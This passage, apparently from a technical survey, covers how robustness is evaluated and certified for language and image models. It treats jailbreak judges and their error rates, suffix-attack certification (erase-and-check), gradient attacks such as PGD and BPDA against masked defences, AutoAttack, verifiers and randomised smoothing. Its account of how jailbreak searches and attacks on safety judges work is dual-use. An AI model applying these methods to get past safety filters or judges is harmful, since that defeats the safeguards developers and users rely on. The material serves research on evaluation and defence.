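They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrower problems with formal definitions, like those norm balls once provided for images. One such problem would let the attacker add only a text of fixed length. Critics of norm balls objected that artificial limits distract from real attackers, and that objection applies here too. But a proof of robustness needs a specified set of inputs.

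### Judging the answer

For ordinary text tasks, the reference output can still be the model's answer to the original input. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, compares the probabilities for the next token before and after a small change, at each step of the answer. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(p, q) = ½KL(p, m) + ½KL(q, m), with m = (p + q)/2,

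which is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2. It measures changes in wording, though, and these can differ from changes in meaning. If a model that always began with "Certainly" now always begins with "Gladly", the divergence at the first token is the largest possible. Conversely, as with KL, the answer can flip from "yes" to "no" while the divergence stays close to zero.

Maloyan also considers systems that turn text into a decision, and measures the expected probability that the decision stays the same after a small change. For localised attacks, the system's vulnerability is at most one minus this probability. This restriction matters because an average over small changes doesn't limit the worst case.

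For jailbreaks, as for class labels, an automatic search needs a smooth stand-in for failure. The usual choice is the probability that the answer begins with a fixed compliant phrase, such as "Sure", which is easy to compute because the model outputs a probability for each token. But a high probability doesn't guarantee a harmful answer. Boreiko and colleagues found that the model Gemma-7b soon gave the target phrase a high probability but often refused immediately after it. A harmful answer can also begin with other words.

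The same gap limits what a proof about the phrase can establish. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) consider certifying that the probability of "Sure" as the first token stays below one divided by the vocabulary size. The most likely token always has at least that probability, so "Sure" can't be the most likely one. They acknowledge that the certificate doesn't cover attacks that aim for a different opening.

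Testers therefore usually ask a judge, often another language model, whether the whole answer fulfils the forbidden request. The judge's verdict of 0 or 1 serves as the output distance. Boreiko and colleagues observe that a perfect judge would solve the jailbreak problem, since a developer could use it to block every harmful answer. Real judges make mistakes, and the table compares the verdicts of three with human labels for 2,000 answers.

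| Judge | Agreement with people | Failed attacks it counts as successes | Successes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, trained for the HarmBench benchmark | 92% | 4% | 18% |
| Llama 3 70B, instructions by Boreiko and colleagues | 91% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama 3 70B, instructions from JailbreakBench | 84% | 3% | 42% |

The last two rows use the same model, so the instructions alone changed the share of missed successes from 6% to 42%. These errors can make a measured success rate too high or too low. With the error rates in the top row, a true success rate of 5% would appear as about 8%, and a true rate of 80% as about 66%. This is why *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) recommends reporting a judge's types of error as well as its overall accuracy, and testing it on more than one collection of answers.

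A crude judge can reverse the ranking of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models. Attacks that translate the request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only looks for refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time according to a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answer was. These attacks ranked best of the eight under the first judge and worst under the second. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

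An adversary may also attack the judge. Maloyan reports that attacks manipulated a small judge model's verdict up to 73.8% of the time, and that a committee of seven different models reduced this to 19.3%. Rando and colleagues add that a defence can score almost perfectly if it filters answers with a model similar to the judge, because both models overlook the same harmful answers.

### Sampled answers

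Language models usually sample each token according to its probability, so f(x') is a distribution over answers. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so unless the sampling procedure discards unlikely tokens, every possible answer has some chance of appearing, including the harmful ones. The worst case over all possible answers is therefore useless as an output distance, because every model would fail on every input.

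A more useful output distance is the probability p that a sampled answer is harmful, which is also the expected value of a perfect judge's verdict. The output tolerance δ is then the largest acceptable p. If an attacker can ask K times and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. To keep that chance below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the per-attempt tolerance δ must be about 0.00001. The threat model should therefore specify the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack led another by 32 percentage points on the same model, but fell 50 points behind after they changed the number of answers and one attack's search procedure.

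Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each of 50 forbidden requests 100 times, without any attack. With one answer per request, none had counted as a success under any of their judges. With 100 answers per request, at least one counted as a success for every request under the refusal-phrase judge, and for half of the requests under the language-model judge. They take this as a sign that a model that initially refuses a request can still behave unsafely.

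However, repeated sampling multiplies the judge's mistakes, as they point out. If a judge wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on half the requests after 100 answers each. At 4%, it will appear to fail on 98%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure how often their judge was wrong, and some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so their figure of 50% isn't a reliable estimate of the true failure rate. Someone would have to read the flagged answers to find out how many were real failures.

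### A guarantee from checking deletions

A guarantee is possible if the attacker starts with a recognisable request and may only add a limited number of tokens. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) note in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that the attacker doesn't need to hide the added text from human readers, and that it can be longer than the request itself.

Their method, erase-and-check, relies on a safety filter that labels a text harmful or safe. If the attacker may add up to d tokens at the end, the method works as follows:

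1. Run the filter on the whole input.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, then delete the last two, and so on up to d.
3. Label the input harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

One of the deletions removes exactly what the attacker added and leaves the original request. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the method is guaranteed to flag every attacked version too. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ additions of 20 tokens, and the method covers them all with 21 checks.

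The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. For an input of 50 tokens:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Limit d | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| at the end | 20 | 21 |
| in one block anywhere | 20 | 811 |
| anywhere, separately | 3 | 20,876 |
| anywhere, separately | 20 | over 100 trillion |

Kumar and colleagues prove that the method detects attacked requests at least as often as the filter detects the originals. As the filter, Llama 2 detected 92% of the originals, and a smaller model trained for the task detected all 120 test requests. The guarantee is the same for every d because it depends only on the filter's accuracy on unaltered requests.

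It is also one-sided, because a filter that flags everything would satisfy it. Each extra check is another chance to flag a safe input by mistake, so Kumar and colleagues measured these errors separately. With additions at the end and d = 20, the method labelled 97% of safe inputs correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with the smaller model. Time is a tighter constraint. With the smaller model, checking every deletion of up to six separate tokens took 28 seconds per input.

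Later work doesn't contradict the theorem but shows how narrow its neighbourhood is. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check against fluent jailbreaks, whose harmful meaning is spread through the whole text rather than contained in a removable block. The attacks succeeded equally often however many tokens the method erased. The theorem doesn't cover such rewritten requests. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes erase-and-check as a heuristic. This is true of the faster variants by Kumar and colleagues that check only some of the deletions, but not of the full procedure.

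Other certificates let the attacker replace tokens as well as add them, but they cover few changes. Chen and colleagues certified a harmful-request detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens anywhere in the input, and one based on Llama 3 against an average of 6.41 in a region at the end. Both detectors average their verdicts over randomly altered copies of the input. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) studies a related defence, whose original guarantee assumed that changing a certain number of characters always disables an attack. The paper assumes only that this happens with high probability, so its guarantee is weaker.

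Larger limits raise the problem of truth proximity. Chen and colleagues observe that 20 added tokens can make a harmful request harmless, for example by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. Erase-and-check would still flag the harmless text, as its guarantee requires, because deleting the added tokens restores the harmful request.

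## Approximate search: attacks that look for the worst case

An attack computes the model's output at some points of the neighbourhood and keeps the point with the largest deviation. The worst-case deviation D(ε) is the maximum over all points in the neighbourhood, so the largest deviation the attack finds is at most D(ε). If that deviation exceeds δ, the model is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on that input. Otherwise, either the model is robust or the attack missed a failure.

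Over a whole test set, measured robust accuracy is at least as high as true robust accuracy, because an image counts as robust whenever the attack fails on it. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the leaderboard of that name, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain that researchers accept this possible overestimate because computing robust accuracy exactly in a norm ball is NP-hard, even for single-layer networks. This means that no known method solves every case quickly.

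### One step along the gradient

With white-box access, an attacker can approximate the loss near x by a linear function. If g is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input, then for a small change r

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + g·r.

Only g·r depends on r, so this is the problem of the linear model again, with g in place of the weights. Under an L∞ limit, the best choice moves every entry by ε in the direction of its slope:

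x' = x + ε · sign(g),

where sign(g) replaces each entry of g with +1, −1 or 0. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Dreossi and colleagues describe it as a first-order approximation that gives the attacker a closed-form solution. Under an L2 limit, the same argument gives x' = x + εg/‖g‖₂.

The predicted rise in the loss under L∞ is ε‖g‖₁. If the slopes for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph average 0.05 in magnitude, a change of 8/255 should raise the loss by about 4.8. That would be enough to change the label, since with ten classes any loss above 2.30 means a wrong prediction.

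The prediction is accurate only while the slopes stay roughly constant. Suppose the input is a single number x, the loss is 1 − (x − 0.3)², the original input is 0 and ε is 1. The slope at 0 is positive, so FGSM moves x to 1, which lowers the loss from 0.91 to 0.51. The maximum is at x = 0.3.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps and computes the gradient again after each one. Despite the name, an attacker uses it to climb. Under an L∞ limit it works as follows:

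1. Start at a random point in the neighbourhood.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every entry by a fixed step size in the direction of its slope.
4. If the new point is outside the neighbourhood, replace it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and keep the best point found.
6. Restart from another random point, and keep the best point from all the runs.

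The projection is easy for an L∞ ball because it handles each entry separately. For example, if a two-pixel image starts at (0.50, 0.02) and the step size is 0.02, two steps that each brighten the first pixel and darken the second lead to (0.54, −0.02). With ε = 0.03, the first pixel may not exceed 0.53, and no brightness may be negative, so the projection returns (0.53, 0). For an L2 ball, the projection shrinks the whole change r to length ε if it is longer.

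On the curved loss above, PGD with steps of 0.1 goes from 0 to the maximum at 0.3 in three steps. *Auto-ART* uses 100 steps of 2/255 for a tolerance of 8/255. Four such steps are enough to get from the original image to the edge of the ball, and the rest let the search change direction.

Dreossi and colleagues also cover minimum-distance and query-only attacks. A minimum-distance attack looks for the nearest failure. DeepFool does this by treating the classifier as linear, stepping to the estimated boundary and repeating until the label changes. A query-only attack such as ZOO estimates the gradient from outputs alone, for example by nudging each input value up and down. Estimating the full gradient this way takes 6,144 queries for one CIFAR-10 photograph.

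### A small network that hides its worst case

The following network takes a single number as input:

f(x) = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3).

Let the original input be 0 and ε be 1, so the neighbourhood runs from −1 to 1. The output is 0 up to x = 0.5, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.75, then stays at 1. The worst-case deviation is therefore 1.

Near the original input, both ReLU units output 0, so the gradient is zero. FGSM adds ε times the sign of zero, which is zero, so the input doesn't change. PGD started at 0 doesn't change it either, however many steps it takes. Both attacks find a deviation of 0, although the model fails for every δ below 1.

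A random start can solve the problem. From 0.6, steps of 0.1 lead to 0.7 and then 0.8, and the output rises from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1. A start above 0.75 has zero gradient too, but it is already at the maximum. The attack finds the worst case from any start above 0.5, a region that covers a quarter of the interval, and gets stuck everywhere else. One random start therefore succeeds with probability 1/4, and at least one of ten succeeds with probability 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or about 94%.

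These odds get much worse with more inputs. If an output moved only when ten inputs were all above 0.5, a random start would succeed about once in a million tries. Nearly all the random points that Casadio and colleagues drew satisfied the properties they tested, as these odds would suggest.

The choice of starting point matters for trained networks too. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) replaced PGD's uniformly random starting directions with directions adapted to the model. Measured robust accuracy fell from 52.98% to 38.08% for a defence called Feature Scatter, and by about 1 point or less for three other defences. According to Dreossi and colleagues, Mądry's team had conjectured that PGD finds the strongest adversarial examples that any gradient-based attack can find. The Feature Scatter result shows that PGD can fall well short of that,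 at least with random starting directions, which are a common choice.

### Defences that mislead attacks

A defence can make the gradient useless to an attack, which researchers call gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. Carlini and colleagues stress that the attack may then fail even though there are as many adversarial examples as before.

For example, a defence might round each entry of the input to the nearest 0.1 before applying the linear model with weights 3, −1 and 2. A tiny change to the input then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and PGD started at x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) returns a deviation of 0. But with ε = 0.1 the adversary may still choose (0.6, 0.4, 0.6). Rounding leaves this input unchanged, and the output moves by 0.6, as it did without the defence.

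In 2018, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to solve this problem. The attacker runs the real model to get its output, but computes the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the part that has no useful gradient. Here, rounding changes each entry by at most 0.05, so the attacker can leave it out of the gradient calculation. The gradient is then (3, −1, 2), and a single sign step finds the worst input.

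Very large scores also mask the gradient. If we multiply a classifier's scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 by 1,000, the predicted label stays the same, but the computer rounds the top probability to 1 and the others to 0. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are then both 0. An attack that uses the difference between the scores still works.

Random changes to the input or the model make each gradient noisy. An attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. Croce and colleagues warn that averaging often works but is not always enough.

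### What an adaptive evaluation requires

Defences can cause attacks to miss the worst case in different ways, so Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which testers design for a specific defence with full knowledge of how it works. They consider tests with existing attacks at default settings of "very limited utility", because researchers tuned those attacks on earlier defences. They also see no reason to study an attacker who doesn't know that the defence exists.

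Testers have to work out why a defence might stop existing attacks, then adapt the attack to get around it. They may need to approximate a rounding step, average over randomness, replace the loss or estimate gradients from queries. They also need to tune the step size and number of steps for each model. Carlini and colleagues advise the defence's designers to try as hard as they can to break their own work.

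Croce and colleagues report that new adaptive attacks broke several published defences that had already undergone adaptive evaluations. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it requires that no attack succeeds, which a list of failed attacks can't establish.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench rules

Adaptive attacks take a lot of work and differ from one defence to the next, which makes scores hard to compare. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, which they presented in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs them in this order:

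1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
2. Auto-PGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aimed at particular wrong classes.
3. FAB, a minimum-distance attack, also aimed at particular wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, a query-only attack that changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help.

The four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The user does not have to choose a step size.

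The DLR loss deals with the problem of very large scores. In its basic form, it is

DLR = −(score of the right class − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, with the first class correct, this is −1.0/1.9, or about −0.53. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change it, and it becomes positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest score.

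Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in 48 of 49 cases, evidently because the earlier evaluations had been too weak. It was more than 10 points lower in 13 cases and more than 30 points lower in 8.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and its team runs the test independently of a model's designers. To keep the scores reliable, it accepts only classifiers that meet three conditions:

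- Their gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- They give the same output every time for the same input.
- They do not solve an optimisation problem each time they process an input.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences which break these rules usually just make gradient attacks harder. They admit that the rules could bias the leaderboard and intend to relax them once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded models. RobustBench accepts models with proven robustness too, and its CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes one. The leaderboard also shows the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found with another attack. This second column has corrected several scores, as the RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ tolerance of 8/255 show:

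| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | How testers lowered the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD |
| Neural ODE block (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% | examples made on the model without the block |
| MeanSparse, first model (2024) | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse, second model (2024) | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |

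The last three defences each add a component to a model that was already adversarially trained. In each case, the new model scored higher than the original under AutoAttack but lower under the stronger attack. For example, the model behind the neural ODE defence scores 66.56% without the ODE block. Adding the block appeared to gain almost 5 points, but the true robust accuracy with it is at most 64.20%.

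AutoAttack is much more dependable on ordinary adversarially trained models. For eleven of them, the leaderboard lists a lower score from combining AutoAttack with another attack, MultiTargeted, but the difference is at most 0.13 points.

### The best scores so far

In April 2026, the best RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ranked by accuracy under the best known attack, was the 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. The model that Mądry's team trained had 44.04% robust accuracy, and an undefended model had 0%. The best entry in late 2020 had 65.87%, so the record rose by about 8 points in the following four years.

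Wu, Song and colleagues reached a higher figure, 74.97%, with a model that is not on the leaderboard, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). The model is a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. They trained it on attacked images, many of them produced by an image generator. The score comes from AutoAttack alone. A stronger attack would probably not lower it much, since the model is an ordinary adversarially trained one, but nobody has proved this.

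Published rankings sometimes use uncorrected scores. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the first MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, although testers using adaptive attacks had already lowered that score to 73.10%. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024.

For ImageNet, the standard L∞ tolerance is 4/255, half the one for CIFAR-10. The top RobustBench entry that Bunzel lists has a robust accuracy of 62.12%, but this figure may be too high because the entry is another MeanSparse model scored by AutoAttack alone. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported 71.0% under AutoAttack on 5,000 images, 11.4 points above the previous record. Their model has a billion parameters, and they trained it on more than a billion web images. The models' true robust accuracy can't be higher at 8/255 than at 4/255,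 but these scores don't otherwise show how well they would do at 8/255.

### Criticism of AutoAttack and attempts to improve it

*Adaptive Auto Attack* adapts its starting directions and stops spending time on images that look too hard to break. Its 2022 paper reports lower robust accuracy than existing attacks in all cases, with about a tenth of the iterations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the margin attack by Robey and colleagues matches AutoAttack without restarts.

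On ordinary models, newer general-purpose attacks may succeed on few images that earlier attacks missed. The 2024 attack MALT lowered the score of the top CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench only from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. But on the same leaderboard, an adaptive attack lowered the score of a MeanSparse model from 44.78% to 42.25%.

Some researchers shorten the full test because it takes so much computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and tests 2,500 images instead of 10,000. Leaving out an attack or steps can only raise measured robust accuracy, but testing fewer images can shift it either way, by up to about 2 points.

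*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) gives some support for the shorter version. It ran all four attacks on its adversarially trained models, and FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the two Auto-PGD attacks had missed. But FAB and Square Attack are included for models whose gradients mislead Auto-PGD, and a tester who omits Square Attack loses a check that helped expose k-winners-take-all.

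*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a different objection. In its experiments, a simple detector that looks at the frequencies in an image recognises AutoAttack's changes at 8/255 almost perfectly. The paper concludes that the benchmark is unrealistically strong, because a real system could reject such images. This is a fair point about attackers who must avoid notice. However, AutoAttack tries only to change the label, not to evade a detector, so the result doesn't show that the detector would stop an attacker who knew about it. Showing that would, by the standard of Carlini and colleagues, require testing an attack on the classifier and the detector together.

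### What a failed attack is worth

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) sums up the advice of Carlini and colleagues as adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and a check that each has converged. AutoAttack provides diversity and some automatic convergence checks, but a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to each defence. Testers can do several things to find out whether an attack failed because the search was poor:

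- Take more steps and restarts. If robust accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, the search was too short.
- Increase ε. At an L∞ tolerance of 0.5, where every image can become the same grey, a robust accuracy above 10% with ten equally common classes means that the attack is missing failures.
- Use methods that fail for different reasons. A query-only attack should not beat a white-box attack, which has more information, so if it does, the gradients are probably misleading. *Auto-ART* compares the two before its main tests and sets a threshold of 0.15 for the difference.

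A proof occasionally limits how many failures an attack could have missed. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, so the attack missed failures on at most 0.4% of the test images. This is encouraging, but the model's designers trained it to be easy to verify, and its ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%. The gap could be much larger for the models at the top of the leaderboard.

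Without a proof, failed attacks give only inductive evidence of robustness. The 94% figure for ten random starts assumes that a quarter of all starts succeed, which a tester wouldn't know beforehand. After ten failed starts, a tester can be 95% confident only that at most 26% of starts would succeed. After 1,000 failures, that limit falls to 0.3%. But the model is robust only if the neighbourhood contains no adversarial examples, and no number of failed starts brings the limit to zero.

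Three ReLU units are enough to show how little room a failure needs. Let

s(x) = ReLU(t) − 2ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2), with t = 20,000(x + 0.5).

A network can output 0 everywhere except in an interval of width 0.0001 just above −0.5, where the output climbs to 1 and falls back. With the original input at 0 and ε = 1, a random start has a 1 in 20,000 chance of landing in the interval, so 1,000 starts all miss it with a probability of 95%. Outside the interval, the network's outputs and gradients are the same as those of a perfectly robust network that always outputs 0. For any finite set of tested points, some network of this kind has a spike that lies between them. More failed attacks make such a spike less plausible in a trained network, but ruling it out requires an upper bound on the deviation that also covers the untested points.

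## Approximate bounds from above: relaxation and smoothing

A relaxation bounds the worst-case deviation D(ε) from above by replacing the exact search with an easier problem that includes every output the network can produce on the allowed inputs, and usually some it can't. The largest deviation in the easier problem, U, is therefore at least D(ε). If U ≤ δ, the model is robust at x. If U > δ, the result is inconclusive, because the network itself may never deviate by more than δ.

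A verifier that works this way is sound but not complete. As Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026) put it in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, it has no false positives but can have false negatives, which are robust inputs that it fails to certify. Rounding can make the verifier unsound. For example, a computer might calculate a bound of 1.4999 when exact arithmetic gives 1.5001. Meng and colleagues found in 2022 that only a few published verifiers took rounding into account.

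### Intervals

Take the small network on which some attacks got stuck, f(x) = ReLU(4x − 2) − ReLU(4x − 3), with the original input at 0 and ε = 1. Its true worst-case deviation is 1, so it is robust for δ = 1.5. Interval propagation tries to prove this by tracking the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could take:

1. The input x lies between −1 and 1.
2. So 4x − 2 lies between −6 and 2, and 4x − 3 lies between −7 and 1.
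3. ReLU turns negative values into 0, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 2, and the second's between 0 and 1.
4. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

Since f(0) = 0, the bound on the deviation is 2. That is more than 1.5, so interval propagation can't certify the network.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for a whole layer in matrix form. If W is the layer's weight matrix and each entry of the input x may move by up to ε, the outputs are centred on Wx and may move by up to |W|ε, where |W| is W with each weight replaced by its magnitude. For the linear model with weights 3, −1 and 2 and ε = 0.1, the rule gives 0.6, which is exact. The bound becomes loose when a later layer combines several outputs.

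### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a ReLU unit's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of the unit is flat from l to 0 and then rises to the point (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this graph is a triangle, and the unit's output a lies inside it if

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle relaxation allows any output in this region. All its conditions are linear, so a standard linear-programming solver can find the largest deviation quickly.

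For the first unit of the small network, l = −6 and u = 2, so its output is at most (4x − 2 + 6)/4 = x + 1. The second unit's output is at least 0 and at least 4x − 3. The difference is therefore at most

x + 1 − max(0, 4x − 3),

which is largest at x = 0.75, where it equals 1.75. The same method shows that f(x) is at least −0.75, so the bound on the deviation is 1.75. This improves on the interval bound of 2, but it is still too high to certify the network for δ = 1.5.

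Both bounds are loose because they treat the two units as if they could vary independently. Interval propagation reaches 2 by combining a first output of 2, which occurs only at x = 1, with a second output of 0, which occurs only for x up to 0.75. The triangle relaxation uses the same x for both units but still constrains each output separately. At x = 0.75, it allows the first unit to output 1.75, which is the weighted average of that unit's outputs at the ends of the interval, with weight 1/8 on x = −1 and 7/8 on x = 1. The same weights would give the second unit an output of 0.875, but the relaxation also allows 0. A convex region for both outputs together would give the exact maximum of 1.

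In deeper networks, each layer adds to the error. Meng and colleagues use an example classifier whose two inputs range from −1 to 1. Its first layer computes u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and v = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1), its second computes a = ReLU(u + v − 1) and b = ReLU(u − v − 1), and the right class leads by a − 2b + 1.5. Interval propagation puts a between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so by these bounds the lead could fall to −0.5. But v is never negative, so a is never smaller than b, and the lead is always at least 0.5. Interval propagation misses this tighter bound because it doesn't track the relation between a and b.

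### Tighter relaxations

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU unit as a function of z. This limits verifiers that relax a network layer by layer, and even the best of them didn't give tight bounds in the experiments in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). Verifiers can get past the limit by relaxing several units together. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one unit at a time, but as a function of all the unit's inputs instead of just their weighted sum z. That wouldn't help with the small network, where each unit has only one input.

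Semidefinite relaxations also track products of the units' values, which makes them tighter but much slower. Nakagawa and colleagues used one in their patch verifier and also relaxed the attacker's choice of patches. This second relaxation raised the bound by only 0.34% on average and cut the running time by more than 97%.

A certificate from any sound verifier is valid, so a tester can run a fast verifier first and a slower one on the inputs that the first didn't certify. Maleki and colleagues did this for a network trained on handwritten digits. The slower verifier alone certified 22% of the inputs in 156 minutes, and the two together certified 36% in 72 minutes. In theory the slower verifier should have certified every input that the fast one did, but it often failed to reach a solution. At most 48% of the inputs could be robust, so the robust share lies between 36% and 48%.

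### Certified training

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how easy they are to certify. The small network's function can also be written as

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(4x − 2)).

Here the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 2, so 1 minus it lies between −1 and 1. The outer ReLU and the final output therefore both lie between 0 and 1. Interval propagation now gives the exact bound of 1 and certifies the network for δ = 1.5.

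Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training lowers a lower bound, the loss at the inputs that an attack finds. The interval version of certified training computes the loss as if the right class had the lowest score its interval allows and every other class had the highest. This loss can be high because the network is fragile or because the intervals are loose, so training makes the network less fragile and the intervals tighter.

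Tight bounds restrict what the network can learn, which usually lowers its ordinary accuracy. Surprisingly, training with intervals works better than training with tighter relaxations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to minimise. A network trained for one kind of bound may also do badly when tested with a verifier that uses another.

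Recent methods combine the two kinds of training. Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" network on attacked images, then train a "student" of the same design to match the teacher's probabilities on attacked images while keeping the interval loss low. As they reduced the weight of the interval loss, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply.

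Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The table gives both accuracies for the networks of Melis and colleagues under L∞ limits. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary | AutoAttack | Certified |
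|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| | student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| | student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| | student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| | student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

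For the CIFAR-10 student at 8/255, true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. The teacher's could be anywhere up to 41.99%, because failing to certify an image doesn't show that it has an adversarial example. The teachers' "about 0%" is based on only the first ten images. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, failed to certify any of them within its limit of 1,000 seconds, but ten failures are compatible with a certifiable share of up to 26%. α,β-CROWN combines relaxation with splitting into cases, so relaxation alone would probably certify fewer images.

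The student's certified accuracy at 8/255 is less than half the best RobustBench model's 73.71% accuracy under attack. The highest certified accuracy Melis and colleagues list at this tolerance is 40.39%, for SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network, but the guarantee applies to a different model. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier:

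g(x) = the class that f is most likely to return for x + noise,

where the noise adds an independent normally distributed number with standard deviation σ to every entry of x. The certificate covers g. Someone who uses f without the noise gets no protection from it.

Suppose f returns "cat" for noisy copies of x with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues prove that g then returns "cat" everywhere within an L2 distance of

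R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is again the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. The proof considers every classifier that would give "cat" at least this probability, and asks which of them loses votes fastest as the input moves. The worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. After a movement of length r, it still returns "cat" with a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of the area to the left of t. This is above one half as long as r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

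Like a relaxation, this argument covers behaviours that the real network may not have, so g can be robust well beyond R. But p alone doesn't guarantee a larger radius, because a network with a flat decision boundary could have the same p, and its smoothed version would be robust only up to R.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class.
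2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and 90,400 of the 100,000 copies get the label "cat". The lower limit for p is about 0.901, and Φ⁻¹(0.901) is about 1.287, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.287 ≈ 0.64. At this confidence level, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate for any given image, so the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 images is at most ten.

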